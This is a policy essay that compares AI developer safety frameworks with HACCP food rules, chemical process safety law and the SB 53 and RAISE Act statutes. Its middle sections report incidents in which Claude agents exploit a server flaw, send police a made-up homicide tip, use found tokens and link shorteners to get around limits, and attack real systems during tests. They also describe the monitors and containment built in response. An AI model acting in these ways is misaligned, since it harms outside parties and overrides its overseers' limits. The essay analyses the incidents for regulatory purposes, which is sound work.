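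Management of change applies when a firm wants to alter its chemicals, technology, equipment or procedures. Before the change, the firm must set out the technical reason, the effect on safety, how long the change will last and who has to authorise it. Then it must train the people affected. Only a like-for-like replacement is exempt. The procedure doesn't help if nobody recognises that something counts as a change. The 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England is the standard illustration of why managing change matters. The plant had removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe, without a proper engineering check. The pipe gave way, and the explosion killed 28 people.

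PSM also requires the firm to begin an investigation within 48 hours of any incident that caused a catastrophic release of chemicals or could reasonably have done so. Near misses are included so that the firm can learn from them too. A poor investigation looks no further than the last person who handled the equipment. At least every three years, the firm must audit its compliance with these requirements, but the auditors may be its own employees. The firm must also look into contractors' safety records and tell them about the hazards they will be working near.

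### An AI agent on the live internet

An AI agent is a model that acts through software tools, for instance by opening web pages and filling in forms. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four groups of unrequested actions that agents took on real websites. Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data restricted by an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state or local government. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

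The sensitive form was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic had set a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, but the page contained no description. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model sent the tip on 18 July, Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, and the police heard about it on 7 October.

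If the law had required Anthropic to write a plan for such tests before running them, how much of the procedure for beef patties and chemical plants would have worked?

### Finding the hazards

Part of the hazard analysis would have been routine. Anthropic had sensibly told the model never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but it had not prohibited sending an ordinary form. A required analysis is good at catching this kind of omission. A HAZOP team that asked what "perform a task on a random page" might lead to would have considered forms quite soon, and would have noticed that some forms go to the police.

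Other cases were much harder to foresee. A more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, needed a scientific tool on a university's server and couldn't reach it. Bot Mutiny reports that the model found a script that returned any file it was asked for, used the script to copy the script's own code, found a flaw in that code and ran commands on the server. No planning team would have predicted that sequence, but one might have written down the general tendency. Anthropic calls it persistence, and it means that Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. Just as the oven kills bacteria however they got into the beef, a plan can guard against a tendency without predicting every form it takes.

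But Anthropic understands persistence much less well than microbiologists understand Salmonella. It doesn't think persistence explains the police tip, where Claude appeared simply to be producing example content. In earlier incidents, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 July, models broke into the systems of three real organisations during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) suggests two causes. One is recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. The other is motivated reasoning, since the models had been told that the environment was simulated and may have explained away signs that it was real. Motivated reasoning can't fully explain the attacks, because Anthropic later edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, and Claude Mythos 5 still attacked.

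A deeper cause may be defective reinforcement learning environments that reward cheating. In one experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments in which cheating was possible. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. It misbehaved more than the same model had before that training, and more than several public Claude models. A firm can respond to such a finding by repairing its environments, as Anthropic has done. But Anthropic doesn't regard cheating in training as the sole cause, so a plan that controlled only that cause would leave others.

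A hazard analysis should also estimate how likely each hazard is. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, ran a hacking exercise with Claude Mythos 5 in which it deliberately left internet access on and the model's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. With so few runs, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%, and it applies to one model on one kind of task. A meat plant can use the same microbiology for years, but a developer has to measure again when it changes the model, and perhaps when it changes the task.

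### Choosing the control point and the limit

The agent's network connection is an obvious critical control point, because everything the agent does to the outside world passes through it. For tests that don't need the internet, the developer can block all network traffic except the link to the model itself. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to do this by default and to check the configuration before every evaluation. It has also built a classifier, a program that checks what the model is about to do. If the model tries to probe or escape its test environment, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human.

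A control like this is better than another line in the instructions, which a model might not follow. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) mentions a separate case in which a Claude model submitted forms on another government website when it should have stopped before sending them. But unlike Salmonella in an oven, a model can look for another way out, as Claude did when it used link shorteners. The developer therefore can't assume that a control point that held for one model will hold for a more resourceful one.

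For a sealed test, the critical limit is no connections to the outside. This is as clear and measurable as a cooking temperature, and a single connection is a failure. Live access has no such limit. The developer wants "no harmful actions", but somebody would have to judge each action, and Anthropic's staff and the Philadelphia police might judge differently. A narrower limit, such as "no form goes out without human approval", is easy to check and would have stopped the false tip. But it might not have stopped Claude Mythos 5 from using access tokens that it found in the settings file of a local government's property map. The developer could add rules about tokens and then link shorteners, but would end up with a list of forbidden acts much like the one that omitted forms.

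A plan for live access would probably combine a few checkable limits with monitoring that relies on judgement. Only the limits resemble HACCP. The monitoring has an error rate that varies with the model and the situation, and there is no equivalent of the formula that relates temperature to time.

### Seventy-two days between readings

Anthropic took 72 days to find the false tip and nine more to tell the police. If the patty plant went that long between readings, everything it cooked in that time would be suspect, but the patties might still be in a warehouse, where the plant could stop them from being sold. A developer can't take back a message once an agent has sent it to a police department, so monitoring the agent afterwards can only limit repeats.

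At the time of the July tests, Anthropic watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling works for finding a fault that affects many runs but works badly for finding a single unusual run, because a firm that reviews 5% of transcripts has a 95% chance of never looking at that run's transcript.

A company can search all its transcripts and still miss incidents. For the July disclosure, Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests. In August, while gathering material for METR, it found a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which revealed a fourth break-in, from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million,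 or just under 2%, that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found nothing else as severe as the four break-ins and published that result on 9 September. It discovered the police tip 19 days later. The tip doesn't contradict the published result, because Anthropic considers it much less severe than the break-ins. But a search designed to find break-ins may well miss a politely worded false statement on a web form.

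Anthropic's eventual corrective action was firm. It switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch" such behaviour. It moved some public evaluations offline and is moving internal agents to centrally managed systems with stronger containment. According to Fortune, Anthropic is also changing its training. These steps closely match what a meat inspector would want: stop the line, fix the cause, and prevent a repeat. The missing part is a duty to people outside the company. Philadelphia's police did not know of the tip until Anthropic told them, and they called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. Their own system had protected them by marking the tip as spam. A written plan could have set a deadline for telling them.

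Verification is harder to carry over. Anthropic tested its new blocking tool against the cases in the October report, and the tool stopped all of them. Passing that test is necessary, but a tool built after an incident should be expected to stop it. To see what "reliably" might require, suppose a monitor misses a fraction p of bad actions. The chance that it catches all of n independent test cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after a perfect score on 300 planted cases, the developer could say with 95% confidence that the monitor misses fewer than about 1% of actions of that kind. The score gives little assurance about kinds of action nobody thought to plant. It's also an open question who should do the checking. Bot Mutiny quotes Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, who welcomed the disclosure but took it as further evidence that independent verification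 is needed.

Record-keeping is the one step where AI developers have an advantage over food plants. A transcript lists the agent's actions in order, often with the reasoning it wrote, and no worker has to fill it in. Months later, the developer can check the transcripts for something nobody had thought to check at the time, which is how Anthropic found the January break-in. This works only if the developer knows which transcripts it has and which ones come from runs where the agent had internet access.

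### Changes and contractors

The July break-ins are the kind of accident that PSM covers better than HACCP. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner left the test environment connected to the internet, although the prompt told Claude that it had no internet access. In one case, the fictional target also shared its name with a real website. Each of these faults might have been harmless in a sealed environment with a well-chosen target. Together they led a model with reduced cyber safeguards to attack real organisations while it was being told that nothing was real. In a process hazard analysis, the companies would have had to consider what could happen if the environment was not sealed, and who was responsible for checking.

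Anthropic says it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. The best practices it drew up afterwards resemble operating procedures. Before a series of tests, the partner has the model try to escape under close supervision, and confirms that the task can be solved, because agents tend to look elsewhere when it can't. The prompt must specify which targets and actions are in scope. It should also phrase boundaries as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. A monitor ends the exercise if the model goes out of scope. Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to these practices, so it now also has something like PSM's contractor duties.

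Management of change carries over best, and Anthropic had already used a version of it for training environments. By the spring of 2026, it was producing these environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month, rebuilt the system and required every repaired environment to pass a new review before it went back into use. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix. Human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed environments in use too long. A bigger gap was that, by Anthropic's own account, the wider hardening effort that spring missed evaluations, especially third-party ones.

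If a regulator applied PSM's rule literally, almost everything at a frontier developer would count as a change. A new model, a new tool, a new prompt and a switch from a sealed network to a live one would all count, because none of them is a like-for-like replacement. Requiring a full hazard analysis for each would overwhelm the people doing it, and they would start copying the previous analysis. A workable rule would need a short review for most changes and a full analysis for a few, such as a new model or new access to the outside world.

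The timetables need adjusting too. An audit every three years is reasonable for a refinery that changes little in that time. The incidents here involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January and Claude Mythos 5 by the summer, so an auditor who came every three years would examine tests of models that the company had long since replaced. Anthropic's risk reports, which come out every three to six months, are closer to the right interval. The 48-hour deadline for starting an investigation transfers easily, but it would have made little difference in Philadelphia, because the 48 hours can start only when somebody knows there has been an incident.

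### What developers' safety frameworks leave out

Developers already have safety frameworks that can be compared with these steps. METR's survey lists the frameworks' common elements as capability thresholds, scheduled tests, security for the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), safeguards on release, conditions for halting, some arrangements for accountability and a process for updating the framework.

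| Step | Usual content of a framework | What HACCP or PSM would add |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | A short list of severe risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks | An open search, including hazards of the developer's own tests |
| Control points | Security of the weights; the decision to release | Every point at which an agent can affect the outside world |
| Critical limits | Capability thresholds | Values that show when a safeguard has failed |
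| Monitoring | Tests of the model at set stages | Regular readings on the safeguards themselves |
| Corrective action | Conditions for pausing release or development | Steps for a failed safeguard, including whom to tell and how soon |
| Verification and audit | Internal sign-off and some outside review | Proof that safeguards work; audits on a fixed cycle |
| Records | Published summaries and model reports | Run-by-run logs that an inspector can ask for |
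| Operating procedures | Little in common | Instructions for running tests, with shutdown rules |
| Management of change | New tests for more capable models | Review of new tools, prompts and network access |
| Incident investigation | Not a standard element | A deadline, a written cause and follow-up |

Some frameworks go further in places, and developers do many of these things without promising them in a framework. Anthropic's real-time classifier, its rules for testing partners and its month-long freeze are examples. But a developer can drop a practice more easily than a published commitment, and it can also weaken the commitment.

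Capability thresholds look like critical limits but serve a different purpose. When a model crosses a capability threshold, the developer needs stronger safeguards, much as a plant needs to put raw beef through the oven. When a reading crosses a critical limit, a safeguard already in place is not working, as when the oven is at 149°F. Frameworks contain a good deal about when stronger safeguards are needed but much less about detecting when a safeguard is not working, although in all the incidents here a safeguard either failed or did not exist.

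Frameworks are also organised around models, while HACCP and PSM are organised around operations. Anthropic had released Claude Haiku 4.5 under a lower safety level than its larger models of the time because it was less capable, but the false tip required no unusual ability. A framework focused on the most capable models would have barely covered Haiku. A plan for "agents that can send forms to real websites" would have covered it on the first day, along with any other model that Anthropic put to the same use.

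## Where fixed definitions come back inside management rules

A plan built around operations can catch a hazard that no list of models would have caught, but only at a firm required to write such a plan. In chemical safety, a list determines which firms must write one. PSM applies to any process that holds a listed chemical at or above a set quantity, which is 10,000 pounds for anhydrous ammonia, a gas farmers use as fertiliser. PSM also covers the manufacture of explosives, as well as flammable liquids and gases as a class, at 10,000 pounds or more. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires similar planning to protect the public under its Risk Management Program (RMP), which has its own list.

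A plant whose only hazardous chemical is ammonia therefore has no duties under PSM at 9,900 pounds but must comply with all fourteen parts at 10,000, which makes the coverage test as rigid as any compute threshold. A firm can't escape the rule by splitting its ammonia between neighbouring tanks, because the rule counts connected tanks, and tanks close enough to be involved in the same release, as a single process.

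### How the chemical lists left out reactive hazards

Congress ordered both lists in 1990 and wanted them to take account of reactive chemicals, which can explode or give off heat or toxic gas when they decompose or meet another substance. OSHA borrowed its definition from the National Fire Protection Association, which had rated 325 chemicals for instability on a scale from 0 to 4. OSHA took the chemicals rated 3 or 4 in the 1975 edition of the association's standard, which supplied 38 of the 137 entries on the PSM list. But the association had designed its ratings to help emergency crews, and they described a pure substance in ordinary storage. The association revised some of the ratings in 1991 and 1994 and later stopped issuing the standard, but OSHA's list did not change.

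The EPA listed chemicals for toxicity and flammability but not for reactivity, because it decided that it lacked the technical information to write a criterion. Reactivity depends on temperature, pressure, quantity, impurities and the other substances in the vessel, so a list of single substances can't capture it.

For *Improving Reactive Hazard Management* (2002), the US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but can't issue rules, collected 167 serious accidents involving uncontrolled reactions in the United States between January 1980 and June 2001. Forty-eight of them killed a total of 108 people. More than half of the 167 involved chemicals that neither set of rules covered. Taken separately, PSM covered the chemicals in 30% of the accidents and RMP in 20%. For about a fifth of the accidents, the board couldn't tell whether the chemicals were covered.

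Many of these accidents happened before either rule existed, so the figures don't measure how well the rules worked where they applied. Nearly all chemicals are unlisted, so it is also unsurprising that unlisted ones cause accidents. The more damaging finding is that OSHA's criterion, even applied perfectly, would have missed most of these accidents. Only 10% involved a chemical that the fire association had rated 3 or 4, and about 60% involved one that it had not rated or had rated 0, meaning no special hazard.

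Yet more than 90% of the accidents involved reactive hazards documented in published literature. The board had some information about causes for only a fifth of the accidents, but more than 60% of those involved poor work in identifying or evaluating hazards. These findings favour the management approach, since a competent hazard analysis, which the law did not require from the firms concerned, could have found what the lists missed.

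### The explosion at West, Texas

On 17 April 2013, a fire broke out at the West Fertilizer Company, which blended and sold fertiliser in the town of West. About 20 minutes after the first reports, ammonium nitrate in the warehouse exploded. The Chemical Safety Board's *West Fertilizer Company Final Report* (2016) lists 15 people killed, 12 of them emergency responders, and more than 260 injured. The company had 40 to 60 tons of ammonium nitrate on site, and the chemical was on neither list. The fire association had rated it 3, which met OSHA's criterion, but OSHA had left it off.

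The company also stored about 34,000 pounds of anhydrous ammonia, more than three times the PSM threshold, but a second definition exempted it. PSM does not cover retail facilities, and OSHA had explained in letters that "retail" included any facility that made more than half its income from direct sales to end users. West Fertilizer sold mainly to farmers, so it counted as retail.

RMP did apply to the ammonia, and the company's 2011 plan named toxic releases, equipment failure and earthquakes as major hazards, but not fire or explosion. The board thinks that a PSM hazard analysis, which must consider a site's layout, would probably have shown how close the ammonium nitrate was to the ammonia tanks, and might have led the company to learn that its fertiliser could detonate. That is possible, but the company had already left fire out of its plan for the same tanks.

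A third list, in a Department of Homeland Security anti-terrorism rule, did include ammonium nitrate. Chemical facilities that held 2,000 pounds or more of certain grades had to file a report with the department. West Fertilizer had up to 60 times that amount and never filed, so the department did not know about its stock until the explosion. Even a list that includes the right chemical doesn't help much if the agency relies on firms to identify themselves.

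The PSM and RMP lists barely changed afterwards. OSHA had considered adding ammonium nitrate in the late 1990s but shelved the idea in 2001, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *West Preliminary Findings*. In 2015 it narrowed its reading of "retail", which by the industry's count would have brought more than 3,800 facilities under PSM, but a federal appeals court threw out the change the next year because OSHA had skipped the formal rulemaking procedure. The EPA amended RMP in January 2017 without mentioning ammonium nitrate and told the board it planned no immediate action, according to the Chemical Safety Board's *Status Change Summary* (2019). In October 2021 OSHA was still considering how PSM should address reactive hazards. In February 2023, almost ten years after the explosion, the EPA said it intended to evaluate ammonium nitrate for listing, according to the Chemical Safety Board's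 *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2023).

### Hazards that a meat plant can leave out

HACCP leaves little doubt about which companies it covers. A company knows whether it runs a meat plant, and so does the Department of Agriculture, whose inspectors are already there. The difficult definition comes next, in the hazard analysis.

A meat plant's plan has to control every hazard that is "reasonably likely to occur". Under the department's rule, that means a hazard for which a prudent plant would set up controls, either because it has occurred before or because there is a reasonable possibility that it will occur in that type of product without those controls. The rule sets no probability threshold and has no closed list of bacteria, so unlike in a category rule, the meaning of the phrase can change with the evidence and the product.

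It also leaves a lot to argue about. Suppose one lot of raw beef in 1,000 carries a dangerous bacterium. A large plant that handles 50,000 lots a year will receive about 50 contaminated ones. A small plant that handles 200 has an 18% chance of receiving any in a given year, and its manager may sincerely believe the hazard is unlikely. The plant's own tests won't correct that belief quickly, because if it tests one lot a month for two years, it has a 98% chance of finding nothing.

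A plant can also exclude a hazard from its plan by pointing to a control somewhere else. For example, a company that grinds beef may buy only from slaughterhouses that certify their meat as tested, conclude that contamination is not reasonably likely, and keep documents to support that conclusion. The department has accepted such reasoning when the supporting programme works. But the later steps of HACCP then no longer cover the hazard, so the plan has no step to detect whether the certificates have become unreliable.

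An AI developer could similarly decide that attacks on real websites are not reasonably likely during its cybersecurity tests because the test environment has no internet connection. In the Anthropic tests described earlier, the environment was supposed to be sealed but wasn't. A developer that had dismissed the hazard because of the seal would have had no second control against such attacks.

### The ban on E. coli O157:H7 in ground beef

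The Department of Agriculture set a fixed rule for one bacterium, E. coli O157:H7, rather than leaving the question to the plants. In the winter of 1992–93, the strain spread through undercooked hamburgers from the Jack in the Box restaurant chain, making more than 700 people ill and killing four children. In September 1994, the department announced that it would treat raw ground beef containing the strain as adulterated, which made the beef unlawful to sell.

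The department had not taken that view of Salmonella, because it reasoned that ordinary cooking makes the meat safe. E. coli O157:H7 was different because many Americans eat hamburgers pink in the middle, a very small number of these bacteria can cause illness, and the illness can destroy a child's kidneys. A company that sells raw ground beef also doesn't cook it, so the last control is left to whoever does. Industry groups challenged the policy in a Texas federal court and lost.

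HACCP came two years later and left the ban in place. A grinder could still argue in its hazard analysis that the strain was not reasonably likely to occur, but that argument was no defence if a test found the strain. In 2002 the department ordered raw beef plants to reconsider their analyses, because new evidence suggested that the strain was more common than the department had thought.

The ban is a category rule, and like many such rules it left out similar hazards. Other strains of E. coli make the same kind of toxin, and a company could lawfully sell raw ground beef that contained them. The department did not begin enforcing a ban on six more strains until 2012. Until then, a plant's own hazard analysis was the main safeguard against them. The ban and the hazard analysis thus compensated for each other's weaknesses.

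### A threshold that the firm writes

The remaining use for a category is to determine when a stronger duty starts. In HACCP, a reading on the wrong side of the critical limit triggers corrective action. This limit is logically the same as a compute threshold, except that the firm sets it. Coglianese and Lazer note that firms choose their own limits under the rules, that the government's guides are not binding, and that plants don't need advance approval for their plans. An inspector can still find a plan inadequate later.

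A firm that writes its own limit has a reason to write a lenient one. If the beef patties from the previous section stay at their peak temperature for 16 seconds, the federal table allows a limit of 155°F, but a cautious plant might choose 157°F. Suppose readings at both plants vary around 160°F in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2°F. About 0.6% of them then fall below 155°F and 6.7% below 157°F. At 16 readings a day, the plant with the lower limit has to stop and investigate about once every ten working days, and the cautious plant about once a day, although their ovens and meat are identical. An inspector who judged the plants by their number of deviations would wrongly prefer the one with the lower limit.

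For cooking, the table stops a plant from going much lower. PSM gets a similar floor from engineering standards. The employer chooses which recognised standards to apply to its equipment, but must then meet them. OSHA said in a 2015 memo that it would presume a violation if a firm departed from a "shall" provision in a standard. If the standard used only "should", the firm could do something else, provided it documented that the alternative was at least as protective. A professional body therefore writes much of the definition and can revise it without waiting for OSHA.

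For most of the limits in their safety frameworks, AI developers have no externally set minimum like the cooking table to stop them from loosening a threshold that a model is about to cross.

### Covering companies instead of models

A fixed definition is hardest to remove from the rules on coverage, so some writers propose basing coverage on something more stable than a model. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that a frontier AI law should apply to large developers as companies. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on covered AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure as an illustration and say a law could count only compute spending or combine several tests.

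They argue, in part, that training compute is hard even to define. If a developer uses one model to generate training data for another, or has to restart a failed run from an earlier point, a law has to specify whether that compute counts, and two states might decide differently. A trigger based on dangerous capabilities also gives developers a reason not to look for those capabilities.

They also point to dangers that don't belong to any single model. A company may guard a valuable algorithm badly or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It may have a highly capable agent that knows nothing about biological weapons and a weaker model that knows about them, and the two together may be more dangerous than either alone. Company-wide duties can cover all these dangers. These duties would also have covered Claude Haiku 4.5, the small model behind the false police tip, however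 little compute Anthropic used to train it.

But the $1 billion test contains another definition. It counts only money the firm spends on training models on broad data, with the stated or foreseeable aim of producing models that can perform a wide range of intellectual tasks at about a human level or above. A company that spent $3 billion on a model for designing proteins could argue that none of it counted. Measuring size by revenue would avoid that argument but would miss a laboratory that has raised billions from investors and sells nothing.

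A company might also divide its research among several subsidiaries, each below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat companies under common control as one, and that with so few firms at the frontier, the split would be obvious. This is convincing, and PSM treats neighbouring tanks in much the same way.

Developers that spend little are a harder problem. According to an article in Lawfare, the Chinese model families DeepSeek, Qwen, MiniMax, Kimi and GLM are now at or near the frontier at a fraction of the cost. Whether their makers would escape the rules depends on budgets that are mostly private, and Qwen's maker, Alibaba, is a large company. But if a leading company spends $10 billion a year on research, a rival that gets close for $500 million would have no obligations. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that dangerous abilities may spread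 to firms well behind the frontier, and they say they have no very good answer for that case. They maintain that the biggest developers would still need rules of their own, which is probably right, but company-based coverage would then be only part of a regime.

### A general duty of safety

A legislature could avoid the question of coverage by putting a duty on everyone. American law has two such duties that cover chemical hazards. One requires every employer to keep the workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm. The other, in the Clean Air Act, requires owners of sites with extremely hazardous substances to identify the hazards of an accidental release, maintain a safe facility and limit the consequences of any release. The second duty can apply to unlisted substances.

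The workplace duty covers only "recognised" hazards. To prove a violation, OSHA has to show that the employer or its industry recognised the hazard and that a feasible way of reducing it existed. The usual evidence is published industry standards, and in 2002 the Chemical Safety Board found none for managing reactive hazards. A firm was therefore most likely to escape liability where its industry had done the least work on a hazard. A frontier AI developer would be in a similar position with any hazard it was the first to encounter.

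The Clean Air Act duty doesn't depend on industry standards, but it works only if regulators use it. By 2002, the EPA had used it to issue an order about reactive hazards in only one situation. The EPA didn't cite West Fertilizer under the duty, though the Chemical Safety Board thinks it probably could have. In 2014, the EPA complained that the board had misdescribed how the agency used the duty. Whoever is right, a duty on everyone doesn't give regulators a list of the firms that most need a visit. It is most useful after an accident, or as a backstop when an inspector is already on the site.

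### Lists that an agency can update

Keeping the list and letting an agency revise it seems simpler. Legislators have tried versions of this for AI. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, notes that the European Commission can amend the EU's thresholds by itself, while California's SB 53 requires only an annual reassessment.

OSHA and the EPA could revise their lists too, but they didn't, partly because every addition has an opponent with a respectable argument. According to Feedstuffs, farm retailers told the EPA that ammonium nitrate is a dry solid and poses no air-release hazard, which is the main concern of RMP. The Chemical Safety Board answered that the EPA had once treated blast waves as a kind of release. When the EPA first set a threshold quantity for high explosives, it used the amount that could produce a potentially lethal blast at 100 metres.

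An agency can also shorten a list under pressure. The EPA added those explosives to its list in 1994, and the manufacturers' association went to court. In 1998 the EPA removed them as part of a settlement in which the association promised measures to improve local emergency response.

A fixed list of chemicals can leave a dangerous process unregulated. In December 2020, a dryer exploded at Optima Belle, a chemical processor in West Virginia, and killed a worker. According to a summary of the Chemical Safety Board's findings by Primatech, a process safety consultancy, neither PSM nor RMP applied to the drying process, the company had no process safety management programme, and the board believed that the gap in coverage contributed to the accident. Eighteen years earlier, the board had told OSHA and the EPA that chemical lists were an inadequate way to cover reactive hazards. Since the accident,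 it has again called on OSHA to cover hazards that arise from combinations of chemicals and from process conditions.

### Making firms study before they are exempt

In its 2002 study, the board also considered doing without a list of reactive chemicals. OSHA could use simple facts, such as a firm's industry, accident history or number of employees, to decide who must do a hazard evaluation. The result would determine how much more the firm had to do. RMP already works a little like this for listed chemicals, since a plant has fewer duties if it documents that a reasonable worst case would not be catastrophic.

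This partly solves a puzzle from the first section, that a firm has to know it must study its hazards before it studies them. The law can define a large group crudely because most members would only have to do a short study. In AI, a low compute threshold could define that group. A developer with a mediocre model would only have to show that the model was mediocre.

The weak point is that the firm judges its own worst case. West Fertilizer, whose risk management plan for ammonia did not mention fire or explosion, might well have studied its ammonium nitrate and concluded that it was exempt. A regulator would have to check at least a sample of the exemptions, including some from firms that expressed high confidence.

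Coglianese and Crum leave the coverage question open, but they illustrate their worst-case test with simple products. The worst case for a film recommendation system might be that customers cancel their subscriptions, and for robotic pizza delivery cars it might be crashes near a college campus. Coglianese and Crum would also compare an AI system's mistakes with those of the people who do the job now, and they accept that the answer may not be clear until somebody has run tests. This approach works tolerably for a product with one purpose, but developers of general-purpose models and their critics disagree about what the worst outcome would be.

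### How much of the definition disappears

| Job of the definition | Example | Who can change it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | PSM and RMP chemical lists | OSHA and the EPA, by formal rulemaking | The EPA was still only planning to evaluate ammonium nitrate in 2023 |
| Which hazards a plan must cover | "Reasonably likely to occur" | The plant, subject to inspection | Plants reassess at least once a year |
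| Which hazards no plan can excuse | E. coli O157:H7 in ground beef | The Department of Agriculture | Six more strains since 2012 |
| When corrective action starts | Critical limit | The plant, subject to inspection | A plant can revise it as soon as it has new evidence |

A fixed definition really gives way to judgement only in the hazard analysis, and even there the department added a ban. Every alternative except the general duty keeps a fixed definition of what is covered. The general duty replaces that definition with an argument about what counts as a recognised hazard or an extremely hazardous substance. The critical limit is still a number, but it is written in the firm's own documents instead of the statute.

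Letting developers write their own definitions helps when knowledge changes quickly. A developer can replace an obsolete test in a week, while OSHA kept a list based on 1975 ratings for decades. The drawback is that firms control the definitions that are easiest to revise, and they have an interest in revising them. A law could let a developer tighten a threshold at once but require it to give the regulator notice, reasons and evidence before loosening one. Coverage is the definition that firms can't safely write for themselves, so a legislature has the most reason to set a deadline for revising it. A deadline wouldn't guarantee a revision, but an agency that did nothing for ten years would be breaking the law.

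## How current AI laws combine plans with categories

California's SB 53 sets a deadline for reviewing its coverage test, but the review produces only advice. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model" and of the developers who owe duties. Under the statute, as copied in AGORA, the department must consider how early a company could know that the law covers it, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could verify the answer. A compute threshold does well on all these points, so if the department recommends a change, it will probably be to the compute number. The legislature would then have to pass a bill to make the change.

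### A Californian plan that nobody approves

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its safety framework. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its mitigations, its use of outside testers, the security of its model weights and the risks of using its own models inside the company. The statute requires only a description on each topic, so a developer that makes little use of outside testers can comply by saying so.

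No official approves the framework or has the power to reject it as too weak. Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, and only over a missing document, a misleading statement, an unreported incident, or a developer's failure to follow its own framework. The attorney general could perhaps argue that a nearly empty document is not a framework, but a coherent framework that demands little would satisfy the law.

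The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. A company at the $500 million revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum is less than one day's revenue for even the smallest large developer. In Coglianese and Lazer's model, a firm carries out its plan when doing so costs less than the expected penalty for ignoring it. If following the framework causes a delay that costs $30 million, a $1 million penalty is far too small to change the decision. Bad publicity might change it. A court might also find several violations in one episode, but the statute has no clause that counts each day as a separate violation.

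A developer can also change the plan, but it must publish any material modification, with a justification, within 30 days. It can therefore loosen a threshold when a model is about to cross it and explain the change up to 30 days later.

SB 53's duty to report incidents is narrow. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, as well as a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests. Nobody reported any injuries, and SB 53 probably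 didn't require Anthropic to report the break-ins to California.

SB 53 better protects the people who might reveal that a developer has broken a promise. Developers may not retaliate against safety staff who report a violation or a specific and substantial danger. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send the person who made the report a monthly update. Because the law does not require audits, these staff may be the attorney general's best source of evidence.

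Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework called for. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the framework required those safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber ability with long-range autonomy. The dispute was about what the framework's wording meant, and a company that expects to be sued over its framework has a reason to word it more vaguely. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to produce its first anonymised report on incidents until 2027.

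According to a California Assembly analysis, industry groups including TechNet opposed the bill unless it was amended, though some groups may not have had time to respond to late changes. The legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need another law.

### New York's closer regulator

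New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. She objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The legislature responded largely by adopting California's categories. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

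Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the final act replaces a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's $500 million revenue test. The act also cuts the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a large developer must "implement, publish, and adhere to" a framework, so New York, like California, makes the plan binding once the developer has written it.

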